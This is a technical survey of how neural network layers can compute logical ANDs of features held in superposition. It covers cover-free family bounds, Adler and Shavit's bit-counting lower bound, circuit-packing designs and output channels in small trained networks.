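Combinatorics offers a more careful count using two-against-k cover-free families, which extend disjunct codes from single features to pairs. For any two features and any k others, some neuron contains both features and none of the k. Wei (2023), in *On Cover-Free Families*, traces the idea to Mitchell and Piper's 1988 work on distributing cryptographic keys, where any two users must share a key that no k others have, even if those others pool their keys.

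To apply this to ANDs, suppose each neuron is on when at least two of its features are active. Two ReLU neurons with biases of −1 and −2 can do this, because the difference between their outputs is 1 when at least two features are active and 0 otherwise. The AND of two features is read as true if all the neurons they share are on.

A true AND always passes this check. If only one feature of the pair is active, at most k − 1 other features are active. In a two-against-(k − 1) family, some shared neuron contains none of those others, so it has only one active feature and is off, and the AND fails the check. If neither feature of the pair is active, up to k other features are. If we leave one of them out, some shared neuron contains none of the rest, so it has at most one active feature and is also off.

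The condition is also necessary. If some k − 1 features covered all the neurons shared by A and B, turning them on together with A would cause a false positive.

Random codes again give an upper bound. Include each neuron in each codeword with probability p. A neuron contains two given features and none of r others with probability p²(1 − p)ʳ. This is largest at p = 2/(r + 2), where it is at least 4/(e²(r + 2)²). There are fewer than m^(r+2) ways to choose the features, so by the union bound

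n = (e²/4)(r + 2)³ ln m

neurons are enough. With r = k − 1, this is of order k³ log m, compared with k² log m for a disjunct code. The extra factor of k arises because a useful neuron must now contain two particular features instead of one.

For a million features with 20 active, the exact union bound gives about 185,000 on/off neurons to compute all 500 billion pairwise ANDs. That is 13 times as many as the same method needs to read the features themselves. A typical-case guarantee removes a factor of k, as it did for reading. For one fixed active set, the main risk of error comes from the 20 million pairs with exactly one active feature, and about 15,800 neurons give a 99% chance that every AND is right.

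The worst-case cost can't be much lower for large k and m. In *Lower bounds for graph reconstruction with maximal independent set queries*, Michel and Scott (2024) prove that the number of neurons in a two-against-k family must be at least a constant times the smaller of m² and k³ log m / log k. When k is small compared with m, they derive this from the bound for disjunct codes.

Suppose we pick a feature A and about k/2 others at random. In any code, on average at most a fraction 1/(k/2 + 1) of the neurons contain A and none of the others. On these neurons, the remaining features must form a (k/2)-disjunct code. Otherwise, k/2 of them would cover some feature B there, and together with the first k/2 they would cover every neuron shared by A and B. The layer must therefore be about k/2 times as wide as a (k/2)-disjunct code.

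The same argument, using Füredi's exact inequality for the disjunct code, shows that a million features with 20 active need at least 1,760 neurons. The minimum for this check is therefore between 1,760 and 185,000.

These bounds are proven for on/off neurons with the all-on check. For ReLU layers in general, the lower bound is only an analogy. Another readout could also use neurons that contain only one of the two features, which the all-on check ignores. Hänni and colleagues don't mention cover-free families, and Michel and Scott use them to study how many queries it takes to find a hidden graph's edges.

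A readout that averages over neurons works better if several of them are free of interference. *Some New Bounds For Cover-Free Families Through Biclique Cover* (Hajiabolhassan and Moazami, 2010) studies families with at least d such neurons for every choice of features. One of the lower bounds that Wei lists for these families grows by a term of order k² with each additional interference-free neuron.

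ANDs of more than two features work the same way. For an AND of w features, the bias becomes −(w − 1), and the matching cover-free families need about k^(w+1) log m neurons when w is fixed. Hänni and colleagues use these larger ANDs to compute any small logic circuit in one layer, because every on/off function is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, A XOR B equals A + B − 2(A AND B). A circuit with L layers of two-input gates may need ANDs of up to 2^L features, so the method suits only shallow circuits.

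### Inputs already in superposition

Inside a network, the input features are usually in superposition too. For this case, a theorem by Hänni and colleagues gives a width of order √m / ε², ignoring powers of log m. Their abstract gives m^(2/3) instead, and their appendix derives √m in a single sentence.

The construction replaces each input feature with its linear readout. The readouts are weighted sums, so the layer can absorb them into its own weights. But each neuron is connected to about pm features and receives interference from all their readouts. With random codewords, this interference is typically about √(pmk/n). Since p is roughly 1/√n, the interference stays small for fixed k only if n is at least of order m^(2/3). The construction as described therefore seems to support the exponent in the abstract, not the one in the theorem.

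The interference matters a lot at realistic sizes. With a million features, 20 of them active, and about 100 neurons shared by each pair, a layer needs about 2.2 million neurons to keep the typical interference at a neuron below 0.25. It would be more efficient to give each feature its own neuron first and compute the ANDs from there.

Both exponents are consistent with Adler and Shavit's lower bound for computation because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the all-pairs task fixes the list of ANDs in advance.

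Superposed inputs are much less of a problem if every pair has its own neuron. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, store the features with random codewords and give each pair a neuron that adds the readouts of its two features. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and a threshold between 1 and 2 gives the AND. They ask how wide the stored vector must be for every AND to be right, with high probability, on a random active set. With the best threshold, the answer is about

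k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

when k and m/k are large. For the running example, this is about 3,200, not much more than the 2,600 to 3,060 needed to read the features alone. The best threshold is about 1.6, slightly above the midpoint, because 20 million pairs have one active feature and only 190 have two.

Keeping the expected number of errors near zero takes a slightly wider vector, of about 3,400 dimensions. One feature with unusually strong interference can spoil many of its million ANDs at once, so rare failures add a lot to the average. Storing the features well enough to compute their ANDs therefore takes fairly few dimensions, provided that the next layer has 500 billion neurons, one for each AND. The difficulty is in using fewer neurons, with each one shared among many ANDs.

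### Random, untrained layers

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer can make every AND readable without design or training. Its weights are all drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and its biases are zero. A AND B can be read by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of the rest, and rescaling the result.

If B is off, its weights don't affect any neuron's output, but they still determine at random whether the readout adds or subtracts each output, so the outputs cancel on average. The same happens if A is off. If both are on, their weights reinforce each other in the neurons whose outputs the readout adds and partly cancel in those whose outputs it subtracts, so the totals vary more widely in the first group. Since a ReLU keeps only the positive totals, wider variation gives a higher average output, and the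 readout is positive.

For fixed k, the error is of order 1/√n, up to powers of log m, so a width of order 1/ε², again up to powers of log m, is enough, as in the designed layer. But the signal is weak. With 20 active features and weights of variance 1, each neuron adds about 0.06 on average to the readout of a true AND, with typical fluctuations of about 3. By a normal approximation, roughly 700,000 neurons are needed for a 99% chance of reading all the ANDs of a million features correctly for one fixed active set. The on/off code needs about 15,800.

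The result also covers superposed inputs, even when m is any fixed power of n, as long as exactly k features are active. For large enough m, random layers then need fewer neurons than either √m or m^(2/3). Because these layers are random, an AND can be readable from a layer that was never trained to compute it. Exactly k features must be active because the rescaling depends on all the activation vectors having nearly the same length. If the number of active features varies, Hänni and colleagues add two layers beforehand to equalise the lengths.

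### Errors over several layers

A deeper network would use these ANDs as inputs to further gates, but computing every pairwise AND at each layer soon breaks the assumption that few features are active. Twenty active features make 190 ANDs true, and those make 17,955 ANDs true in the next layer. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues therefore consider circuits with m chosen gates per layer, at most k of which are on at a time.

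Errors can also grow, because each neuron adds up many imperfect readouts. If every layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and the features would no longer be readable. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each layer of gates, which re-encodes the same features with less error.

The correction layer gives each feature a new random codeword of about √(n/k) neurons, with a random weight of 1 or −1 at each. Every neuron multiplies the readouts of its features by these weights and adds them up. If the readouts were exact, the total would be a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. The layer rounds the actual total with a staircase function built from eight ReLUs, which returns the nearest whole number between −2 and 2 whenever the total is off by less than 1/3.

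Rounding removes all the old errors. It rarely introduces new ones, and only when at least three active features share a neuron and their total falls outside the range. The remaining error is the ordinary interference between the new codewords, which is of order √(k/n).

The random signs are important because the errors of the AND readouts described earlier all point the same way: a readout can be too high but never too low. With random signs, they mostly cancel. Each neuron is connected to about m/√(kn) features. If each readout has an error of about √(k/n), the error in the neuron's total is about

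k^(1/4) m^(1/2) / n^(3/4).

For fixed k, this stays below 1/3 only if n is at least of order m^(2/3), so a layer of n neurons can clean up about n^1.5 features.

With a million features, 20 of them active, a layer needs about a million neurons, each built from eight ReLUs, to keep the typical error at a fifth of the permitted 1/3. Superposition therefore saves nothing at that size and helps only when there are many more features. A billion features would need about 100 million neurons.

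Hänni and colleagues make their most general claim by alternating the two kinds of layer. They state that a network with 2L layers can emulate a circuit of depth L with m gates per layer, provided L grows no faster than some power of m. The network needs a width of order m^(2/3)k², up to powers of log m, where k is the most gates that may be on in any layer. They claim this works for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that stay within that limit.

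The proof is only a sketch, and Shi and colleagues describe the supporting material as a draft. Some features may feed a great many gates, which would cause too much interference. The appendix deals with this by splitting the circuit into more balanced pieces, but it asserts without proof that such a split exists. The claim is plausible but isn't yet an established theorem.

Hänni and colleagues cite what they call weak evidence that real networks correct errors. In experiments on the smallest version of GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around its activation vectors. Small changes to a vector barely affected the model's output, as would happen if later layers rounded them away.

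## How many bits it takes to specify a layer's logic

Computing every pairwise AND involves no choice, but a layer that computes a particular list of ANDs must record in its weights which pairs are on the list and where each result goes. Adler and Shavit count the bits in that record and use the count to derive a lower bound on the number of weights and neurons.

### One architecture for many tasks

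Suppose the input has m on/off features and the network must produce m' outputs, each the AND of two features. A task is an ordered list of m' pairs, such as "output 1 is A AND B, output 2 is A AND C". Adler and Shavit consider a single universal architecture that can perform every task in some family, with its parameters alone determining which one. Formally, it is a fixed function T of a bit string and an input. Each task F in the family must have a parameter string P(F) such that, for every permitted input u,

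T(P(F), u) = F(u).

T need not meet any other condition, because the proof concerns only the length of the string. T can have any activation function and any pattern of connections, and it need not be a neural network or even computable. The features may be in superposition at the input, the output, both or neither.

### Counting the orders

Two tasks that differ on some permitted input can't share a parameter string, because T would then give the same output for both. An architecture therefore needs at least as many strings as there are tasks.

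To get a large family, fix m' pairs and vary only the order in which their ANDs appear at the output. This gives m'! tasks. As inputs, permit only the m' patterns in which the two features of one listed pair are on and everything else is off. Each of these makes exactly one output true, so it shows where that pair's AND is. Any two orders disagree about the place of some pair, and therefore differ on some input. There are 2ᴮ strings of B bits, so a network that makes no errors needs

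B ≥ log₂(m'!) ≈ m' log₂ m' − 1.44m'.

For example, three features form three pairs, whose ANDs can appear in six orders. Two bits can distinguish only four orders, so specifying one of the six takes three bits.

Adler and Shavit also allow strings of different lengths. A few orders can then have very short strings, but fewer than one order in 500 can have a string more than ten bits shorter than log₂(m'!).

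### Allowing errors

A trained network's random mistakes don't affect the bound as long as each answer is right more than half the time, because running the network repeatedly and taking the most common answer removes them. Mistakes that recur on the same inputs are harder to deal with, because two tasks that differ on only one input can share the same string if the network is allowed to get that input wrong.

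The error rate also depends on which inputs are counted. With a million features and a list of 12 million ANDs, a random pair of active features has only about a 1 in 42,000 chance of being on the list, so a network with no parameters that always outputs zeros would be right on nearly all such inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore measure the error rate only on the m' inputs that make an output true.

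Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of those inputs, with ε below 1/2. Adler and Shavit build a set of orders in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. They choose one order at a time and discard those too close to it. Each choice removes at most m'!/((1 − 2ε)m')! orders, so the final set has at least ((1 − 2ε)m')! members.

This set works like an error-correcting code: its members differ enough that a damaged copy of one is still closer to the original than to any other. Running the network on all m' inputs gives a table of outputs that matches the right order on at least a fraction 1 − ε of them. Any other order in the set differs from the right one on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, so it matches the table on less than 1 − ε. The table therefore identifies the order, so each order in the set needs a different string. For any fixed ε below 1/2,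 these strings still need Ω(m' log m') bits.

*A Lay Introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"*, whose author also worked on the all-pairs result, calls the counting idea arguably "obvious" but the rigorous treatment of errors difficult. For orders, a direct count is simpler and gives a slightly stronger bound, with ε in place of 2ε. A single table can match at most m'!/((1 − ε)m')! orders on a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, so the network needs at least ((1 − ε)m')! strings.

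### From bits to neurons

When a layer's input and output both have n entries, its weights form an n × n square. A network with a fixed number of such layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has a total number of bits proportional to n². To hold Ω(m' log m') bits, it needs a width of

n = Ω(√(m' log m')).

Conversely, a network of width n can compute at most O(n²/log n) outputs if it must be able to produce them in any order.

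A square layer with 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights. At 16 bits each, they hold 268 million bits, which is enough to specify the order of about 12 million ANDs. Each AND takes about 22 bits, somewhat more than the 16 bits in one weight. With even 13 million ANDs, the possible orders would outnumber the parameter settings by a factor of about 2 to the power of 20 million, so the layer could produce almost none of those orders.

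The same number of on/off neurons could store far more features than they can compute. By the Bloom filter formula, 4,096 neurons can store any 20 active features out of more than 10⁴², with one expected false positive. Adler and Shavit describe this as an exponential gap between representing features and computing them.

The comparison is a little misleading because the storage figure measures the neurons' states on one input, while the computation figure measures the contents of the weights. Shi and colleagues point out that an output can have a short representation even if the function that produces it has no short description. Adler and Shavit also prove the same lower bound for a network that only rearranges its m input features. The gap therefore exists even without any logic, because recording an arbitrary arrangement of many features takes far more bits than recording which few of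 them are active.

### How much of the bound comes from order

Suppose there are 5,000 features, which form 12.5 million pairs, and the layer must compute the AND of each of 12 million of these pairs. Specifying which pairs to include takes about 3 million bits, and specifying the order of the outputs takes another 265 million.

Adler and Shavit also prove weaker bounds for unordered outputs. Without errors, the network must distinguish every way of choosing m' of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which takes at least

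m' log₂(m(m − 1)/(2m')) bits.

The bound is still of order m' log m if the list includes only a tiny share of all pairs, but it falls to order m' if the list includes a fixed fraction of them, such as half. Allowing errors on fewer than one-eighth of the test inputs, Adler and Shavit prove a bound of Ω(m') for lists of up to half the pairs. They start from 2m' candidate ANDs and again use an error-correcting code, this time to pick selections that differ in many of their members. For square layers of fixed depth and precision, the required width is then only of order √m'.

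The limit for the 4,096-neuron layer depends on what it has to be able to specify:

| Tasks the layer must be able to perform | Most ANDs |
|---|---|
| Every order of one fixed set of pairs | 12.2 million |
| The same, with errors on 10% of the test inputs (direct count) | 13.5 million |
| Every ordered list of pairs from a million features | 6.9 million |
| Every set of pairs from a million features, in any order | 16.4 million |

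Inside a trained network, the order of intermediate features probably matters little. If two features swapped codewords, the next layer could swap the corresponding weights, and the network would compute the same function. The unordered count therefore seems fairer for inner layers. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds may overstate the limits on tasks where order does not matter.

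### Description length, not interference

An ordinary computer program, which has no superposition or interference, would have to obey the same bound. For each output, it could store the index numbers of the two input features, which takes 40 bits when there are a million features. The minimum from counting ordered lists is about 39 bits per output.

The bound also doesn't rise with k, the number of active features, because its proof uses inputs with only two. Interference could push the required width above the bound, but for k = 2 Adler and Shavit construct a network with O(√m' log m') neurons, so interference adds at most a factor of order √log m' to the width.

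*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) states a similar limit informally for more general computations. It describes how to pack many small networks into a large one when only k of them are active at a time. The large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the small ones together, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that any design could use fewer parameters than the small networks' total, since every operation takes some bits to specify. They later reported errors in the mathematics that did not much change the main conclusions.

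Converting a number of bits into a number of neurons requires the assumptions about depth and precision, because a deeper network has more weights at the same width and a more precise weight holds more bits. Adler and Shavit cite work on networks that memorise Q arbitrary examples with only about √Q parameters. Those parameters still contain about Q bits in total, because each one is very precise.

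The bound also does not limit the parameters needed for any single task. An architecture built for one task needs no parameter string, and even within a large family some tasks have short descriptions. For example, "Output i is the AND of features i and i + 1" is a complete description however many outputs there are. Most lists have no such rule, so the bound does apply to nearly all lists chosen at random. The logic in a language model presumably lies between a simple rule and a random list. Links between particular people and their birthplaces may be nearly arbitrary, while grammar is quite regular.

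### Why computing every pair can take fewer neurons

A square layer with 16-bit weights would need about 1.08 million neurons to produce all 500 billion pairwise ANDs of a million features in any chosen order. The random code described earlier makes all these ANDs readable with about 185,000 on/off neurons.

These figures are compatible because the tasks differ. There is only one set of all pairs, so specifying it takes no bits. The order of the ANDs is set by the readouts, which aren't included in the neuron count, and matching a readout to its pair takes about 39 bits for each of the 500 billion readouts. If the next layer had to pick out an arbitrary 12 million of the ANDs and pass them on in a chosen order, its weights would have to specify that choice, and the bound would apply to that layer.

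Adler and Shavit attribute the difference to the original all-pairs construction keeping its inputs and outputs out of superposition. This is only part of the explanation, because their bound on bits holds with or without superposition. Superposition matters to the bound on neurons because it keeps the weight matrices square. If each input feature has its own neuron, even a narrow layer can have many weights.

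The construction by Hänni and colleagues for superposed inputs also needs fewer neurons than the formula gives. Its width grows like √m or m^(2/3), whereas the formula's √(m' log m') grows slightly faster than m when m' includes every pair. Only the fixed task and the uncounted readouts can explain the difference here. Shi and colleagues add that the accuracy of the readouts can't explain it, because a threshold at 1/2 turns approximate answers into exact ones. *Compressed Computation* trains a small network on the all-pairs task and also limits only the number of neurons. The network has plenty of parameters, so it stays far from the limit on bits.

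### What the bound implies for compression

Engineers use several methods to make trained networks run with less memory or computation. Pruning removes weights, quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Adler and Shavit say their bound limits how far pruning and distillation can go while preserving a model's "expressibility", the range of functions it could compute with different parameters.

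The claim is correct in this form. If the 4,096-neuron layer had 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, it could specify only roughly 3.3 million ANDs. If it kept 16-bit weights but only a tenth of them, the limit would be about 1.8 million, even counting the information in the positions of the remaining weights.

But someone compressing a trained model usually wants to preserve the one function it computes. Adler and Shavit's introduction goes further than the abstract and describes a limit on compression "without sacrificing computational accuracy". The bound doesn't imply such a limit for an individual model, which may compute a function with a short description or use only part of its capacity. If the 4,096-neuron layer computed just 2 million ordered ANDs, the count would allow compression to about a seventh of its size. Finding a limit for a real model would require knowing how many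 features it computes and how arbitrary they are. Shi and colleagues similarly say that applying the bound to pruning or distillation would require showing that the model's task meets its assumptions.

In the abstract of the paper's 2024 version, Adler and Shavit made a stronger claim about "lottery tickets", small parts of a large untrained network that can learn a task about as well as the whole. They wrote that any such part must have Ω(m' log m') parameters, however large the original network. The bit count supports this only if the same positions are used for every task. When the positions can vary, they carry information too. Naming one weight's position takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so each remaining weight can account for order log m' bits, provided the original network isn't vastly larger than the list. The count then shows only that Ω(m') weights must remain. Adler and Shavit no longer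 mention lottery tickets in the abstract they published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### A proposed extension to language models

A trained language model computes one function, but the same architecture could compute many others if trained on different text. Adler and Shavit suggest using this to extend their bound by considering copies of the architecture trained on many different shuffles of a corpus of r words. If any two sufficiently different shuffles always led to functions that differ on enough inputs, the earlier argument would apply to these functions, and they suggest the architecture would then need Ω(r log r) bits. They don't try to prove that the shuffles would lead to such functions.

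Even if the premise were true, the figure would be too high for a long corpus, because words repeat. With a vocabulary of V words, there are at most Vʳ texts of length r, so r log₂ V bits are enough to specify any one of them. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 17 bits per word, however long the corpus is.

The premise also seems doubtful. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys nearly all other patterns. A model too small to memorise its corpus would learn little from shuffled text except these frequencies, which are the same in every shuffle. Most of these models would then make nearly the same predictions, so there would be few distinct functions to count. The argument looks more promising for models large enough to memorise their training text, but for those it would mainly measure the capacity needed for memorisation.

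## A network that computes chosen ANDs with nearly the fewest neurons

To show that their lower bound is nearly the best possible, Adler and Shavit designed a network that computes any chosen list of m' pairwise ANDs with O(√m' log m') neurons per layer. The features are in superposition throughout the network, including at the input and output. The paper's abstract gives a smaller figure, O(√(m' log m')), but the theorems prove the larger one, which also fits the abstract's count of O(m' log² m') weights. For a million ANDs, the theorems' formula gives about 20,000 neurons per layer and the abstract's gives about 4,500, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors. The main result assumes that at most two features are active.

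### Compressing and decompressing

The compression matrix C has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Each entry is 1 with a probability of order log m / n, and 0 otherwise. A feature's column is its codeword, a random set of about log m neurons, much like the codewords of a Bloom filter. Multiplying C by the list of feature values gives the activation vector, in which each neuron's value is the number of active features whose codewords include it.

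The decompression matrix D estimates each feature by averaging over its neurons. An active feature adds 1 to every neuron in its codeword, so its estimate is at least 1. An inactive feature's estimate comes only from active features that share its neurons. For example, if a million features have about 20 neurons each in a layer of 20,000, only about one pair of features in 50 shares a neuron. Sharing one neuron with an active feature adds 1/20 to an inactive feature's estimate. Adler and Shavit prove that, with high probability, the estimates for inactive features are at most of order 1/log m, so a threshold of 1/2 recovers the input exactly.

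The network can't apply that threshold directly, because D produces one number per feature and the layer has too few neurons to hold them all. Instead, the design always multiplies D by another matrix in advance. Suppose a layer only has to rearrange its features according to a matrix P. The product CPD decompresses the features, rearranges them and compresses them again, but is only n × n. *A Lay Introduction* identifies using one weight matrix for all these steps as a new and useful idea.

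The threshold comes afterwards, when each of the n neurons should be at 0 or at least 1. Two ReLU steps are enough:

y = ReLU(x − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

Together they turn every value up to 1/4 into 0 and every value from 3/4 upwards into 1, so small errors disappear completely.

### Where the square root comes from

The errors must be small enough for this threshold, and that determines the width. Suppose every codeword has w neurons. Two active features turn on about 2w neurons, each of which also belongs to about mw/n other features. So about 2mw²/n inactive features get a false reading of 1/w. When the layer compresses the readings again, each one reaches a given neuron with probability w/n. The expected interference at that neuron is therefore

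(2mw²/n) × (1/w) × (w/n) = 2mw²/n².

With w of order log m, this stays below a fixed limit if n is of order √m log m.

The constant factor matters a lot in practice. For a million features with 20 neurons each, a layer of 20,000 neurons would have an average interference of 2, which would make the signal unreadable. The layer must also be right at every neuron for all 500 billion pairs of active features. By a rough estimate, a cutoff of 1/4 requires about 900,000 neurons to rearrange a million features and about 40 million to rearrange a billion. Interference is never negative in this design, so a cutoff just below 1 would also work and would reduce the 900,000 to about 115,000.

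### One AND per input

In the simplest version of the AND task, each input feature appears in at most one AND. The network decompresses the inputs and sends both inputs of each AND to the same random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so one active input isn't enough to turn it on. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes similar codes in small trained networks.

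Suppose A AND B uses neurons 1 to 4 as its channel, and C AND D uses neurons 4 to 7. The table shows the neurons' outputs after the first ReLU, followed by the average over each channel.

| Active features | Neurons 1–3 | Neuron 4 | Neurons 5–7 | A AND B | C AND D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When A and B are on, each neuron in their channel receives 2, and the bias reduces this to 1. When A and C are on, both ANDs are false, and six of the seven neurons each receive 1, which the bias reduces to 0. But neuron 4 belongs to both channels, so it receives 1 from A and 1 from C and outputs 1, as it would for a true AND. Changing its threshold would not separate the two cases, because its input is 2 in both.

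The second decompression averages over each channel, which reduces this error from 1 to 1/4. The network then gives each output a new random codeword and compresses again. In the second row of the table, the neurons of the new codeword for A AND B receive 1, while those for C AND D receive 1/4. In the third row, both sets receive 1/4. The final threshold keeps the 1s and removes the rest, as long as the two new codewords don't overlap. Real channels have more neurons, so each accidental coincidence contributes less to the average and some overlap does no harm.

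A neuron with one active input and a little interference is slightly above 0 after the first ReLU. The network can apply the two-step threshold there too, because the vector then has only n entries.

Each neuron outputs exactly 0 or 1, so any number of these layers can follow one another without accumulating errors. A tree of pairwise ANDs then computes ANDs of more than two features. The random codewords occasionally fail, but the designer can test every pair of active inputs and draw new codewords if any pair gives a wrong answer. When compressed, the weights take only a constant number of bits each on average, which matters for the comparison with the lower bound because that bound counts bits.

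This design scales better than the m^(2/3) of Hänni and colleagues, which Borobia and colleagues attribute to thresholding after every stage. But Hänni and colleagues also round between stages. The more important difference seems to be that Adler and Shavit use much shorter codewords, so most inactive features read exactly 0 instead of each contributing a small error.

### Inputs that appear in many ANDs

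A feature's influence is the number of outputs that can change when that feature switches on or off. For a list of ANDs, it is the number of ANDs that contain the feature. For example, the feature "this text is in English" might appear in thousands of ANDs, and a feature for the name of a village in only one.

An input with influence t must send its value to t output channels, which takes about t log m' neurons. Two active inputs therefore share about (t log m')²/n neurons by chance. With 20,000 neurons and channels of 20 neurons each, the average overlap is half a neuron at t = 5, about 19 at t = 31, and around 180 at t = 100. An overlap of 19 is nearly as many neurons as a true AND turns on. Adler and Shavit therefore call an input light if it appears in at most m'^(1/4) ANDs, which is 31 for a million ANDs, and heavy if it appears in more. They divide the list of ANDs into three parts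 and give each part its own neurons.

For ANDs of two light inputs, the network uses output channels as before, and each input's codeword is the union of its channels.

For ANDs of two heavy inputs, it gives each input one random codeword that doesn't depend on which ANDs contain it. In the example, each codeword has about 630 neurons, and any two share about 20. The network reads each AND from the neurons its two inputs share, as in the all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues. These longer codewords cause more interference per input, but a list of a million ANDs can contain only about 63,000 heavy inputs.

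ANDs of a heavy and a light input are the hardest. If the heavy input appears in at most √m' ANDs, it again gets a random codeword, and each light input uses a random selection of its heavy partners' neurons. Adler and Shavit call inputs that appear in more than √m' ANDs super heavy. Each one uses a fixed fraction of the neurons in this part of the network, so two together would turn on a large share of the layer and make many false ANDs look true.

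To prevent this, a special neuron switches off all the mixed ANDs when two super-heavy inputs are active. No mixed AND can be true then, because only two features are active. The part of the network for heavy pairs computes the AND of the two super-heavy inputs.

### More than two active features

The special neuron causes a problem when a third feature is active. If two super-heavy inputs and a light one are on, the neuron switches off the mixed ANDs and could suppress a true one. Adler and Shavit solve this by making many copies of the network, arranged in pairs. For each pair, they assign every input at random to one copy or the other. A copy switches itself off if more than two of its inputs are active. The whole network gives the right answer if, for every two active features, at least one copy receives those two and no other active features.

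With k active features, one random assignment isolates a given pair of them with probability 1/2^(k−1). Covering every possible active set takes O(k 2^k log m) copies, which multiplies the number of neurons by the same factor. For a million features with 20 active, k 2^k log₂ m is about 420 million, and a direct union bound gives about 250 million copies. Using one neuron per AND would take only a million neurons. By the formula, superposition saves neurons at k = 20 only for lists of more than about 10²² ANDs. Even three active features require about 280 copies of 20,000 neurons each, or 5.7 million neurons.

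The theorem therefore gives no useful design for a realistic layer. Hänni and colleagues' width of m^(2/3)k², which isn't yet fully proved, grows much more slowly with k. At k = 20, ignoring logarithms, the copying scheme needs fewer neurons than theirs only when there are more than about 10²⁸ ANDs.

But the exponential growth comes from how the scheme divides the inputs, and a different division avoids it. If each copy includes each input with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2, the probability that a copy contains two given active features and none of the other 18 rises from about one in a million to 0.0015. About 160,000 copies are then enough. They form a two-against-(k − 2) cover-free family, with copies in place of neurons, so their number grows like k³ log m. For a million features, however, 160,000 copies with seven neurons each would still use more neurons than giving each AND its own.

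Many lists may need no copies. Adler and Shavit note that most parts of their network work for any constant number of active features, except mainly the special neuron for super-heavy inputs. If every input is light, the interference estimates suggest that the width grows roughly in proportion to k. They expect light inputs to be the usual case in practice but don't measure this. Li and colleagues find that when each AND has its own neuron, the width of the stored vector grows only like k log m for typical inputs, so reading ANDs from a superposed code doesn't add an exponential factor either.

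The inputs probably have to be restricted in some way. Adler and Shavit credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer can't compute such lists for unrestricted inputs with substantially fewer neurons than ANDs, unless the orthogonal vectors conjecture is false. This widely used conjecture is about how quickly an algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

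### Packing whole circuits into a network

Bushnaq and Mendel's 2024 design packs many small networks, or circuits, into a large one. It did not require exponential resources, but its error calculation for several layers was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, June 2025) gave a repaired version, and a correction note was added to the original post that August.

Suppose there are T circuits with d neurons per layer, at most k of which are active, in a network with n neurons per layer. In the repaired design, typical errors stay small if kTd²/n² is small. For every circuit to work on every input, Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that the number of circuits can reach about

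T = n²/(k²d²),

ignoring logarithms. A circuit has d² weights per layer and the network has n², so the circuits' weights can add up to about 1/k² of the network's. Bushnaq and Mendel had estimated 1/k.

Each circuit neuron has copies on several network neurons, and two circuits share at most one of the network neurons that carry any given circuit neuron. Kautz and Singleton's codes limit overlaps in a similar way. Small inputs must have no effect on inactive circuits, so network neurons that serve only inactive circuits stay off. Without this, errors would grow by a factor of about √(Td/n) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network.

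Most of the remaining error comes from active circuits leaking into inactive ones, which then leak back into active circuits in the next layer. This error first appears in the second layer, so it doesn't show up in experiments with only one layer of computation. The circuits can have graded values, which the network can't round to 0 or 1, so the errors in active circuits add up with depth.

For a fixed circuit size, the required width grows like k√T. Adler and Shavit's design has the same square root, but with an exponential factor instead of k. The circuits here are independent and don't share inputs, so the closest comparison is with ANDs that each have their own two inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that the result may not carry over directly to circuits that use one another's outputs.

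*Rotations in Superposition* tested the repaired design with hand-set weights. Each circuit had four neurons per layer and, when on, repeatedly rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle. The researchers put 557 circuits into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, which would hold only 250 without sharing neurons. On average, the circuits did better than a constant guess for the first three of five rotations. All 557 did better than that guess for two rotations when one circuit was active at a time, but with three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. Once the errors grew large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, and the errors grew faster than the theory predicted.

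The 557 circuits together had less than 1% as many weights as the network. One of the researchers commented that the theory works when T(d/n)² is below 0.004. For this network that means at most 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without superposition. By this criterion, superposition helps only when the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. Bushnaq doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. A language model may need fewer independent circuits than it knows facts, because facts with the same answer, such as "Paris", could share one.

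## What small trained networks learn

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, because training can settle on any weights that perform well enough. Researchers have looked for the codes described above mainly in networks with one hidden layer and at most a few hundred neurons, where they can choose the features and inspect every weight.

### Output channels in trained networks

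Adler and colleagues trained networks on logical formulas to see whether they would learn output channels, in which both inputs of an AND send their signals to the same set of neurons. Their first example has 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output neuron. The formula divides the inputs into eight pairs and is true if both inputs in at least one pair are on.

The code can be read from the signs of the weights, without running the network. A hidden neuron with a positive weight to the output supplies evidence that the formula is true. On these neurons, the two inputs of a pair have nearly identical weights, and the neurons where both weights are positive form the pair's channel. In one trained network, inputs 3 and 11 share a channel of six neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15), and inputs 9 and 13 share a channel of four (0, 6, 8 and 14). All these neurons have negative biases,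 as in the hand-built design.

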